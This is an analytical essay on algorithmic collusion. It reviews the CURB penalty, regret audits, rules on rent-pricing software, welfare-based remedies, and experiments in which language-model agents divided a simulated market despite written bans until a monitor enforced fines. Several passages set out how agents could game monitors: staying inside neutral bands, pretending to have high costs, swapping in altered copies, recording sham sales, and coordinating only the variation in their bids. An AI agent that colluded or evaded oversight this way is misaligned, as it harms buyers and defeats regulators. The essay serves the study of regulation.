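Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the logit-demand market described earlier, where two sellers each charge 1.473 at the Nash equilibrium and 1.925 as a full cartel. The programs chose among 15 prices, and each version of the test had 20 runs of 3 million periods. The collusion index is the sellers' average profit above the Nash level, divided by the extra profit they would earn as a full cartel, so it is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 for a full cartel.

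| Condition | Average prices of the two sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.814, 1.824 | 0.882 |
| Platform rule using current prices | 1.446, 1.720 | 0.071 |
| Platform rule also using past prices | 1.516, 1.567 | 0.043 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.473, 1.475 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.473, 1.475 | 0.002 |

Under the platform rules, a marketplace uses sellers' prices to decide which seller to show to buyers. The comparison is not quite fair to these rules, because the programs trained under them but were tested in a market without them. The results therefore show only how much of the rules' effect remained after they were removed.

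Both parts of CURB mattered. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and belief injection alone hardly changed it. A strength of 0.05 had little effect, and 0.1 had a partial effect. With three sellers, which the theorem does not cover, the index did not come close to zero until the strength reached 0.5.

CURB also worked when the sellers chose quantities. The index fell to zero at λ = 0.5, whereas giving the sellers only noisy information about each other reduced it partially. In another test, Sivachandran and Paleja replaced the tables with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate payoffs. Every strength they tried in that test reduced collusion substantially.

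The largest penalty strength that Sivachandran and Paleja tried in the price tests was 0.5, which is below the theorem's threshold, λ*. They measured profits in multiples of what one seller earns in a full cartel, and on that scale the payoffs span about 0.99. Since d* cannot be greater than 1, λ* is at least 0.99 even if every label is correct. For sellers who charge the cartel price and threaten a permanent return to the Nash price, λ* is about 2.9 (derived here using a unit cost of 1, which the Nash price implies, although the paper's appendix gives the cost as zero). The threshold is only meant to be sufficient, so smaller penalties may work, and they did in these tests, but the theorem does not explain why.

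The collusion index also measures the sellers' profits, not the buyers' welfare. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that one rises as the other falls, which is roughly right in these markets, although the sizes of the changes can differ. Under the platform rule that uses current prices, the index is only 0.07, but buyers lose about a sixth of what they would lose under a full cartel, because one of the two products is still expensive (derivation).

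### One payoff function, three classes

Coordination harmed the buyers in all these tests. To find out whether a history-based rule can replace a welfare test, researchers need to test it where coordination has neutral or beneficial effects.

The duopolists and the toll owners share one payoff formula. Each agent chooses a number x_i, which is a quantity or a toll, and earns x_i(1 − x1 − x2). The economist Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out in 1968 that rivals who choose quantities face the same mathematical problem as sellers who choose prices for complements, which are goods that people use together.

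The same formula describes two companies that fish in the same lake. Company i sends out x_i boats, and each boat catches 1 − x1 − x2, so adding boats reduces the catch per boat. Running a boat costs nothing, and both companies sell at a world price of 1, which they are too small to affect.

The duopolists' results therefore hold in all three games. The agents each choose 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium and 1/4 if they coordinate, and the same threats can sustain the agreement. The table shows what happens to the third parties, who are the buyers of the good, the travellers and the people who eat the fish.

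| Agents | What x_i stands for | Third-party welfare, w | Change from 1/3 each to 1/4 each | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival sellers | Quantity | (x1 + x2)²/2 | −7/72 | harmful |
| Toll owners | Toll | (1 − x1 − x2)²/2 | +5/72 | beneficial |
| Fishing companies | Number of boats | Constant | 0 | neutral |

A rule that uses only payoffs and past actions receives the same data from all three games, so it must give them all the same class and get at least two wrong. More data would not help, because the games would produce identical data however long they were played. A rule that picks a class at random would use the same probabilities for each game, so on average it would also get at most one of the three right.

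CURB is a rule of this kind. When it applies the same criterion in each game, the distances, thresholds and penalties are also the same. If it works as intended, all the agents go back to 1/3. The buyers recover 7/72, the travellers lose 5/72, and the fishing companies together lose 2/72, which no one else gains. Belief injection would even give the toll owners invented experiences in which raising the toll is profitable.

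The same argument applies to other tests that rely only on behaviour. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in a graph of how sellers' strategies respond, without using demand data or a benchmark price. Two of its measures track the collusion index more closely when sellers are more patient. But agents with the same strategies produce the same graph whether they sell rival goods or own two halves of a road.

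Building the meaning of x_i into the rule would separate these three games, but only because the designer already knows how quantities, tolls and boats affect outsiders, which is the knowledge a welfare test uses. Even complete knowledge of the market is not always enough. Two pairs of duopolists could have the same customers, costs, quantities and prices, but one pair's factories are in a desert and the other's do their neighbours damage worth 0.8 per unit sold. As calculated earlier, agreeing to sell less harms third parties in the first case and benefits them in the second, yet neither market's records show the difference.

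Behaviour history can still be useful. If a regulator has already established that two firms sell competing products to people whose welfare matters, and that no other group has much at stake, the regulator knows whether coordination will raise or lower those people's welfare. A history-based rule can then show whether the firms are coordinating. CURB was tested in exactly this kind of market.

### Tuning the defection criterion

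Sivachandran and Paleja anticipate part of this problem by suggesting that a designer could tune the defection criterion so that CURB penalises only harmful coordination. They did not test this, since coordination hurts buyers in every market in their experiments.

None of the criteria they offer includes third-party welfare. Apart from the median rule, there are three:

- An action is a defection if it departs from the agreed course. In all three games, this applies to anything other than 1/4.
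- An action is a defection if the most it could ever earn is no more than the Nash payoff. Among 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 there is no such action, so this criterion does not even flag cheating. If the agents could choose any number from 0 to 1, it would flag only choices below 0.127 or above 0.873.
- An agent has defected if its payoff exceeded the other agents' payoffs by an unusually large amount. An agent that chooses 3/8 while the other chooses 1/4 earns 3/64 more than the other in each game.

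The median rule is unsafe to reuse because it treats prices and quantities differently. A designer who applied the price version to the toll road would label a low toll as defection, even though an owner cheats by charging more.

A designer could try to write a criterion that includes w, but the criterion labels one agent's actions, and harm depends on what all the agents do. Defection also often helps third parties, though in some games it hurts them. When one of the duopolists cheats and sells 3/8, the buyers' surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.195, but when a toll owner cheats, the travellers' surplus falls from 0.125 to 0.070.

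Relabelling the harmful actions as defections would not solve this. The total variation distance between two sets of responses is the same in either order, so swapping the labels leaves the exact penalty unchanged. Swapping them would also make belief injection worse, because if selling little counted as defection, the invented experiences would show sellers cutting their output without being punished.

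A designer could instead use the criterion to flag defections in markets where coordination is harmful, and flag nothing in other markets. This would work, but someone would first have to run a welfare test on every market.

The distance can also be large when nobody is threatening anyone. In the simulated price market, a seller that picks the most profitable reply to its rival's last price charges about 1.68 after a price of 1.97, and about 1.46 after a price of 1.43 (derivation). If the rival alternates between those prices, the distance is 1, the same as for a seller with a strict policy of punishment. In their tests, Sivachandran and Paleja ignored reactions in the opposite direction to a punishment, but this reaction goes in the same direction, so it would still count. The penalty would therefore fall on ordinary competition, though only temporarily, because two sellers who both behave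 this way end up at the Nash price, where the distance is zero.

### High prices without threats

A rule based on detecting threats also misses harm that agents cause without making threats. CURB assumes that programs which learn to charge high prices have learned a penal code. Sivachandran and Paleja take this assumption from a well-known 2020 experiment, in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues forced one Q-learning program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

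Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. They then stopped the programs from learning and looked for its cause. When they forced one program to raise its price, the other cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, just as it did after an undercut. In about nine pairs out of ten, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the return does not show that the programs had forgiven anything.

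They also tested whether cheating was profitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would have predicted. But the best possible deviation plan would have raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had both programs playing a best reply to each other. A penal code requires mutual best replies at every point, so the other 1,023 pairs had not learned one. When programs from different pairs met, a collusion index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which suggests that the high prices were a pattern specific to each pair and not a strategy that either program would use against other opponents.

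These results cover one kind of program in one market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also stopped training after a fixed number of periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' behaviour was stable. But five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained by the original method led to the same conclusions, with an average gain of 10.4% from the best deviation. CURB may still lower prices in such markets, since the programs react to each other's prices, whatever the reason. But a theorem about penal codes does not apply to programs that haven't learned such codes. Prices well above the Nash level harmed buyers whether or not a threat kept prices that high.

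According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a program may also learn to charge high prices in most situations because they were profitable in the ones it encountered, without learning to punish anyone. A competitor could exploit such a program by undercutting it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices can also end up high when sellers fit the wrong model of demand to their data and then set the price that looks best under that model.

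All these sellers are making mistakes, but prices can also stay high when sellers maximise their profits and don't threaten each other. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) show this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, contradicting a traditional view among economists that high prices last only if sellers do one or the other: make threats or fail to maximise profits. In their main model, two sellers offer the same good, buyers want a fixed total amount, and the cheaper seller gets all the demand. Sellers can set prices up to 1, in small steps, and at the Nash equilibrium prices are at most two steps above zero.

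The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned over the same periods. The second seller draws its price at random from a fixed distribution every period and never reacts to the first, so it cannot threaten anybody.

Suppose the second seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first seller does best by charging 1/2, which undercuts the second seller half the time and earns 1/4 on average. The second seller makes the sale when its price is below 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average. Since one unit is sold each period, buyers pay 3/8 on average instead of almost nothing (derivation, ignoring the size of the price steps).

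The second seller can do better if the chance that its price is above p is 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e to just under 1, where e is about 2.718, and it charges 1 the rest of the time. The first seller then earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e at any price in this range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 its best choice. Both sellers earn about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74 (derivation). Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same values numerically for up to 200 price steps. Their proofs guarantee only that prices stay above zero by a much smaller fixed amount.

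They also prove that if the first seller's algorithm meets a stricter no-regret condition, described below, neither seller can gain by switching to any other algorithm, apart from amounts that become negligible over time.

CURB's signal would be close to zero here. The second seller ignores the first, and the first learns from long-run averages, so a single price barely affects what either does next. Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether their signal remains informative when something other than punishment keeps prices high. In this case it does not, although buyers pay almost three quarters of the monopoly price.

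Approving algorithms one at a time would not solve the problem. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use a common type of no-regret algorithm, one that favours whatever would have done best against the rival's average behaviour so far. The same algorithm can therefore be part of a competitive market or of one with near-monopoly prices, just as selling 1/3 could be part of a harmful, neutral or beneficial joint action.

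### What regret audits detect

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes another history-based test, in which a regulator checks each seller's behaviour for missed profit rather than for threats. A seller that keeps earning less than it could in the market it faces may be doing so because of an understanding with its rivals.

Their measure is calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. For each price a seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price that would have earned the seller the most on those occasions, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The regret is the average gain from making all these replacements. A seller passes the audit if its regret approaches zero over time. This is also the stricter condition in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result.

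A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show with an example why this is too weak. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 in equilibrium. Instead, seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned seller 1 more than this combination, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures this missed profit.

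Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the simpler test can fail even when nobody has private information. One seller can steer another into high prices much of the time, and both still pass. They also make the audit easier to use. The first version required sellers to try every price occasionally, so the regulator could estimate what each price would have earned. In the new version, the regulator assumes the highest regret compatible with the data, and a seller passes if even that is low.

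A regulator who audits both sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market would catch the one that sets prices at random, because it earns about 0.37 per period when it could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the other. An audit of only the seller with the no-regret algorithm would find nothing, although that seller earns just as much from the high prices.

The audit is still a history-based rule, so the argument from the three games applies to it too. It also accounts for costs. Regulators seldom know a seller's exact costs, so Hartline and colleagues let a seller pass if any cost in a plausible range would make its behaviour competitive. They write the test for prices, but the same comparison works for quantities and boats. The table applies it to our agents, whose true cost is zero.

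| Joint action | Regret per agent at zero cost | Unit cost at which the agents would pass | Effect on third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers sell 1/4 each | 1/64 | 1/4 | harmful |
| Sellers sell 1/3 each | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| Sellers sell 3/8 each | 1/256 | −1/8 | beneficial |
| Toll owners charge 1/4 each | 1/64 | −1/4 | beneficial |
| Fishing companies send 1/4 each | 1/64 | 1/4 | neutral |

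If the regulator knows that costs are zero, the audit catches the sellers' harmful agreement, but it also fails both beneficial joint actions and the fishing companies. If the regulator thinks costs could be as high as 1/4, the sellers' agreement passes, because two competing sellers with that cost would also sell 1/4 each. The toll owners still fail, because their low toll would make sense only if each traveller brought in another 1/4 in some other way, perhaps at a service station. Giving agents the benefit of the doubt about their costs therefore favours the agreements that hurt buyers, because restricting sales looks like the effect of high costs, while expanding sales looks like the effect of implausibly low ones.

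Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can pass the audit by acting as though their costs were higher or by ignoring information that would lead them to lower their prices. In the 2025 paper's simulation, Q-learning programs that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of costs the regulator considered possible extended far above their true costs. The paper concludes that the regulator should investigate which costs are reasonable for the market.

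A failed audit doesn't prove collusion either. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that sellers can fail because their algorithms make statistical mistakes or because they have learned collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which each seller copies the other's last move. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to fail both kinds of seller because good algorithms that pass are available to everyone. That may be a reasonable rule for sellers, but it doesn't show whether their mistakes harm customers, since a seller that charges too little by mistake fails the audit while its customers benefit.

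The 2025 paper calls the audit "consequentialist" because it judges the results of a particular run rather than the algorithm itself. However, the audit measures how much profit the seller missed and does not account for the buyers' welfare.

An audit based on regret can also miss collusion when bids vary for reasons the auditor can't see. This variation means that even honest sellers show some regret, so a usable audit has to tolerate it. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) studies conspirators who keep each seller's bids looking competitive on their own and coordinate only the variation. Their regret is no higher than that of honest sellers, so an audit lenient enough to pass an honest market passes them too. To detect the collusion, a regulator would have to compare several sellers' bids with each other and then rule out that the sellers were all responding to the same change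 in demand.

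## Choosing between a general ban, case-by-case sorting and a price on harm

Sorting joint actions by their effect on third parties costs money and sometimes gives wrong results. A regulator may therefore do better with a cruder rule that bans or permits all coordination of a given kind. Economists and competition lawyers compare such rules by their error costs. For each rule, they add up the harm from bad conduct it allows, the benefit lost from good conduct it stops, and the expense of applying it.

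Suppose 60% of the agreements in an industry are like the duopolists' and each leave third parties 7/72 worse off, while the other 40% are like the toll owners' and each leave them 5/72 better off. (The figures for sellers and toll owners in this section are derived.) Banning all the agreements loses 0.4 × 5/72, or about 0.028 per agreement, in forgone benefits. Allowing them all loses 0.6 × 7/72, or about 0.058, through harm. An authority that sorts the agreements and gets 10% of each kind wrong loses about 0.009 per agreement, plus the expense of investigating. Sorting is therefore best if an investigation costs less than about 0.019, and a ban is best if it costs more.

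The choice depends on how common harmful agreements are. The table shows the loss per case, with the same gains, losses and error rate, and a cost of 0.01 per investigation.

| Share of agreements that are harmful | Ban | Permission | Sorting | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.017 | permission |
| 60% | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.019 | sorting |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.020 | ban |

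Case-by-case sorting is best when between about 18% and 73% of agreements are harmful. Above 87%, a ban is better even if investigations are free, because the harm from agreements the authority approves by mistake outweighs the benefit from the few good ones it allows. In the case where 60% of agreements are harmful, even free sorting is worse than a ban once the error rate exceeds about 32%.

These calculations assume that the agents propose the same agreements under every rule. In practice, sellers who know that 10% of harmful agreements are allowed may keep rewording theirs and trying again, which would not help them under a general ban. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, more than half of these sellers will succeed within seven attempts.

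In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should worry more about stopping good conduct than allowing bad conduct. High prices attract new competitors, who gradually undo the harm, whereas a mistaken precedent deprives everyone of a useful practice for as long as it stands. If new competitors halved the harm in the 60% case, the loss from permission would be 0.029, almost the same as from a ban. But entry can be slow. The truck makers the European Commission fined in 2016 had coordinated for 14 years.

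### Per se prohibition and the rule of reason

American competition law uses both general bans and case-by-case sorting. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal "per se", meaning without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the parties could have achieved the same benefit with a less harmful restriction.

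In *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court defended per se rules on the ground that they avoid long and often fruitless economic investigations. It applied such a rule in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees for patients with certain insurance plans. The doctors said the limits saved patients money, but the Court condemned the agreement without finding out whether this was true. It accepted that per se rules prohibit some agreements that a full inquiry might have found reasonable, and thought that certainty and cheaper trials justified this.

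The Court has also kept some agreements out of the per se category. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers sold broadcasters a single licence for all their music at one price. This was literally price fixing, but without it a broadcaster would have had to negotiate with each composer, so the Court sent the case back for examination under the rule of reason.

A per se rule therefore makes sense when nearly every case in a category is harmful, and the rule of reason makes sense when the category is mixed. To choose between them, a court needs a feature that identifies the category without a full welfare test. Price-fixing between makers of the same product is easy to describe, and experience suggests that it nearly always hurts buyers. Shared pricing software is newer and harder to classify.

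### Where current rules draw the line for pricing algorithms

*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) explains why shared pricing software is a mixed category. A specialist company may set prices better than its clients can, for example by reacting faster to changes in demand. But if it sells to several competitors, it may also design the software to stop them from undercutting each other. Harrington cites research on American apartment rents that found signs of both effects. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, and where more buildings used it, rents were higher even in buildings without it.

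The best-known case, against RealPage, has produced settlements but no verdict on whether its rent-setting software harmed tenants. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved the company's settlement with the US Department of Justice. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage may no longer use landlords' confidential data to help set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. Tenants sued separately, accusing dozens of landlords of fixing rents through the software. Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reported in October that a judge had approved settlements of those claims worth about $360 million.

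North Carolina and Washington, D.C., are still pursuing their own claims. Monterose (2026) reports in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the Washington case. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who does not consider the tenants' settlement the final word on algorithmic pricing.

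The settlement with the Justice Department restricts an input, landlords' private data. Compliance is much easier to check than whether rents are too high. But the settlement doesn't stop landlords from coordinating through advertised rents, much as Anthropic's simulated sellers matched prices through a public board. It also prevents uses of private data that might help tenants, such as predicting which flats will stand empty and cutting their rents early.

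California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*. Using or distributing such a method is illegal as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person to adopt its recommendations. Brumfield (2026), in *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that the law also covers public data, that it does not define coercion, and that some lawyers think the agreement clause mostly restates existing law. The coercion clause applies whether the recommended price is high or low, so it could also cover a platform that forces sellers to charge less.

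A related law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies from $1 million to $6 million. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs only have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible and need not rule out that the companies acted independently. This lower bar means fewer harmful agreements go unpunished, but more harmless companies face expensive litigation.

PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports that in June drivers relied on AB 325 in a proposed class action against petrol station operators, including Walmart, BP and Marathon. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, the complaint alleges that stations using Kalibrate's software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon. It also cites marketing material in which a station sells 2.2% less fuel and earns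 $587 more per week. If the station's costs and customers stayed the same, this matches the duopolists' pattern of selling less at a higher price. No court has tested these allegations.

New York went further by making it illegal for landlords to knowingly or recklessly follow rent recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked this provision because it probably violates the right to free speech. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the court read the provision as also covering a landlord who takes advice from a consultant who uses software to analyse public rents. The court thus objected that the provision would catch too much harmless conduct.

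The decision was narrow. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) reports that the judge called it a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, and *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 28 October 2026) reports that RealPage opposed the request. A separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete remains in force. New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, avoids part of the problem by focusing on competitors' non-public information and parallel pricing.

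Harrington offers a way to tell from prices whether companies adopted shared software by agreement. In his model, if they coordinated their decisions to adopt it, the developer designs it so that their average price rises as more of them use it, as the manager of a cartel would. If each company decided independently, the developer does not design the software to soften competition, even though doing so would make its clients richer. The users' average price then does not depend on how many others use the software, and it is the same as that of non-users.

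He proposes the test, which uses behaviour as evidence of an agreement, for cases where records of communication are insufficient. He thinks banning competitors from using the same company's algorithm would be extreme and that the evidence does not justify it. His test could still give a false alarm if the analyst does not allow for demand. Landlords may be more likely to buy the software in cities where rents are about to rise, and prices and adoption would then rise together without any agreement.

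| Rule or test | What it looks at | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department | Input: landlords' private data | Approved in May |
| California's AB 325 | Input (competitors' data), with an agreement or coercion | In force |
| New York's rule for landlords | Input: advice from coordinating software | Blocked; the state has asked the court to reconsider |
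| New York's ban on helping landlords collude | Agreement | In force |
| New Jersey's law | Input (non-public data), agreement and parallel pricing | Takes effect in July 2027 |
| Harrington's test | Behaviour, as evidence of agreement | Research proposal |

Instead of measuring third-party welfare directly, each of these rules uses a sign of harm that is easier to measure, but the New York case shows that such a sign can be too broad. Designers of pricing programs or platforms could instead measure welfare and build the result into the agents' incentives in at least two ways.

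### Penalising threats only when third parties lose

CURB penalises a program for treating others worse after they defect, whether or not the coordination harms anyone. A selective version would apply the penalty only when third parties are worse off than at the baseline. The program's reward would be

payoff − λ × distance × h,

where λ and the distance are the same as in CURB. The new term, h, is 1 when w is below w0 − ε and 0 otherwise. Of the three groups of agents with identical payoffs, only the duopolists would pay. The toll owners could keep their low tolls, and the fishing companies could keep their agreement.

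The condition also gives the program a reason to sell more. The original penalty is the same whatever the program does next. With the condition, the penalty stops if one seller raises its sales from 1/4 to 5/12 while the other stays at 1/4, because total sales then reach 2/3 and the buyers are back at the baseline. The penalty can also be small. Coordination earns each seller only 1/72 more per period than competition, so if the distance is 1, any λ above 1/72 makes the agreement worth less than competing. It would take experiments to find out whether learning programs would then return to competition.

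Someone other than the agents, such as the platform or a regulator, has to estimate w and w0 in every market, though only well enough to tell whether w is below the band. They must also keep w0 up to date. If a bad harvest halved both sellers' stock, buyers would be worse off than at the old baseline, and the penalty could fall on sellers who had never coordinated.

Agents could game this rule in several ways:

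- They could stay just inside the neutral band. With ε = 0.03, the sellers can cut their output to 0.31 each without a penalty. They keep almost half of what the full agreement would earn them, and the buyers lose 0.03.
- They could pretend to have high costs, as in a regret audit. If the regulator believed in a unit cost of 1/4, the full agreement would count as neutral.
- Their owners could replace a program that has a bad record with a slightly altered copy. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that nobody has settled how much a program must change before it counts as a new one.

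Alternating between high and low output would not help the duopolists, even if the regulator looked only at average welfare. At total output Q, their joint profit is Q − Q² and the buyers' surplus is Q²/2, so for any given average surplus they earn the most by keeping Q constant.

The larger gap is one that CURB already has, because sellers who harm buyers without making threats can still pay nothing.

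### Making agents share the gains and losses of third parties

The other remedy puts a price on harm directly and does not require detecting threats. A designer adds a share k of consumer surplus to each seller's payoff, so seller i's reward becomes

q_i(1 − Q) + k × Q²/2.

Two sellers who coordinate fully maximise the sum of their rewards, Q − Q² + kQ². This sum is largest when their total output Q is 1/(2(1 − k)). When k = 1/4, that total is 2/3, so even a perfect cartel would produce the original Nash quantity. Sellers who don't coordinate would also produce more than before, with a total output of 1/(3/2 − k).

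| Share k | Total sold with coordination | Buyers' surplus | Total sold without coordination | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| 1/8 | 0.571 | 0.163 | 0.727 | 0.264 |
| 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

At k = 1/4, coordination is neutral compared with the original Nash equilibrium, but it leaves buyers 0.098 worse off than they would be if the sellers did not coordinate under the same reward. At k = 1/2, coordination makes no difference, because the sellers give the good away whether or not they coordinate.

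The same formula works for the toll owners without anyone first classifying their agreement. With k = 1/4, coordinated owners charge a total of 1/3, down from 1/2 without the reward, while owners who act separately charge a total of 0.6. Travellers benefit from both the reward and the coordination. The fishing companies behave as before because their actions don't affect the people who eat the fish.

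For software, the designer can add the reward as a number during training, so no money changes hands. Paying real companies would be expensive. At k = 1/4, the coordinated sellers would receive a total of 1/9, half of the buyers' surplus. If the buyers paid it, they would be left with 0.111, less than the 0.125 they would get under an ordinary cartel. The share rises with the number of sellers, and getting ten coordinated sellers to produce their Nash quantity takes 90% of consumer surplus.

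A charge avoids this expense. Each seller pays k times the amount by which buyers' surplus falls short of w0, and nothing if there is no shortfall. With k = 1/4, coordinated sellers again choose a total of 2/3, and so do competing sellers, who pay nothing. But unlike the reward, the charge depends on a baseline, w0, so sellers could again gain by overstating their costs.

Both versions require measuring how much third parties gain or lose, not just whether they lose. Adding the same error to every estimate does not distort the reward's incentive, because the same quantity still pays best. An estimate that captures only part of each change weakens the incentive. If the designer's data cover half the buyers, k = 1/4 has the same effect as k = 1/8, and coordination still leaves the buyers 0.059 below the Nash level.

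A remedy that leaves out a whole group of third parties can be harmful. In the earlier example, each unit sold does the neighbours damage worth 0.8, so a designer who added only consumer surplus to the payoff would make third parties as a group worse off.

Sellers could also fake the measured benefit. If the authority calculates surplus from sales records, the duopolists can sell 1/2 to real customers, record another 1/6 in sham sales to each other and appear to sell 2/3. The authority should check prices as well as quantities, because the price would be 1/2 instead of the 1/3 expected if they had really sold 2/3. In markets where w includes product quality, the sellers would have a reason to buy good reviews.

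### When enforcement discourages useful cooperation

Over-deterrence occurs when people give up useful conduct because they fear a penalty meant for something else. Idowu and colleagues discuss it in a survey of how anti-cartel tools, such as fines and rewards for whistleblowers, might apply to AI agents. They warn that if a system penalises all coordination, agents may become too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation would help. They call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem".

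AI agents make this harder, because agents with the same training data or similar designs may act alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues suggest that each field may need its own baseline for what competitive behaviour looks like, and that this baseline may be unknown in new applications. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how much useful cooperation any penalty prevents.

Chica and colleagues penalised pricing programs on simulated platforms when their prices exceeded the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Penalising high prices targets the harm more directly than penalising threats does, and it would spare toll owners who agree on low tolls. But it would also penalise a seller that charges more because it has improved its product.

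A penalty large enough to deter collusion can be excessive. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) state that the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. Each of the two sellers gains 1/72 per period by colluding. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching them in any period, the fine must be at least 10/72, or about 0.139, which is more than a seller earns in a period.

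The toll owners also gain 1/72 each from their agreement. If the monitor flags them as often as it flags the sellers, the fine that stops the sellers also stops the toll owners, which leaves travellers worse off. If it flags them half as often, they keep their agreement as long as the fine is below 0.278. The authority can then choose from a range of fines that stop the sellers but not the toll owners, and this range widens as the monitor gets better at distinguishing the two groups. Raising fines to make up for poor detection can therefore stop beneficial agreements too.

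### Rules for language-model agents in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules can stop language models from dividing up a market. Two simulated companies, which could not communicate directly, each decided how much of two products to make. Pairing three small models with themselves and with each other gave six combinations, and each ran 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set.

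With no rules, the models tried to maximise profit. Under a written ban, their instructions also prohibited collusion and market division. Under the enforced rules, a separate program checked the companies' output for signs of market division and could warn a company, fine it 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Companies that changed their behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines.

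The researchers measured how far each company specialised in one product and how far one company dominated each product, then compared both measures with their values at the Nash equilibrium. They used these comparisons to assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
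| Runs in the severe tier | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Companies' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with it than without it. In the error-cost calculation, an unenforced ban that agents ignore is therefore roughly equivalent to permission. The enforced rules lowered the average tier in all six combinations, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

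Innocuous instructions may even lead agents to divide a market sooner than aggressive ones. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a similar market for ten rounds. Models told to produce efficiently split the products between them after two rounds, while models told to dominate their competitor had only partly specialised after five. With so few rounds, the result is anecdotal, but it suggests that screening instructions for suspicious words would be a poor substitute for watching what agents do.

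Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their monitor to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some early collusion. Even so, it acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It rejected 244 suspension requests because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. At least 34 of the 43 runs that ended in the mildest tier included a warning or a penalty (derivation). In these runs, the monitor may have stopped collusion early or punished harmless behaviour. We can't tell which from the results, because no run under any of the rules ended with "no evidence" of collusion.

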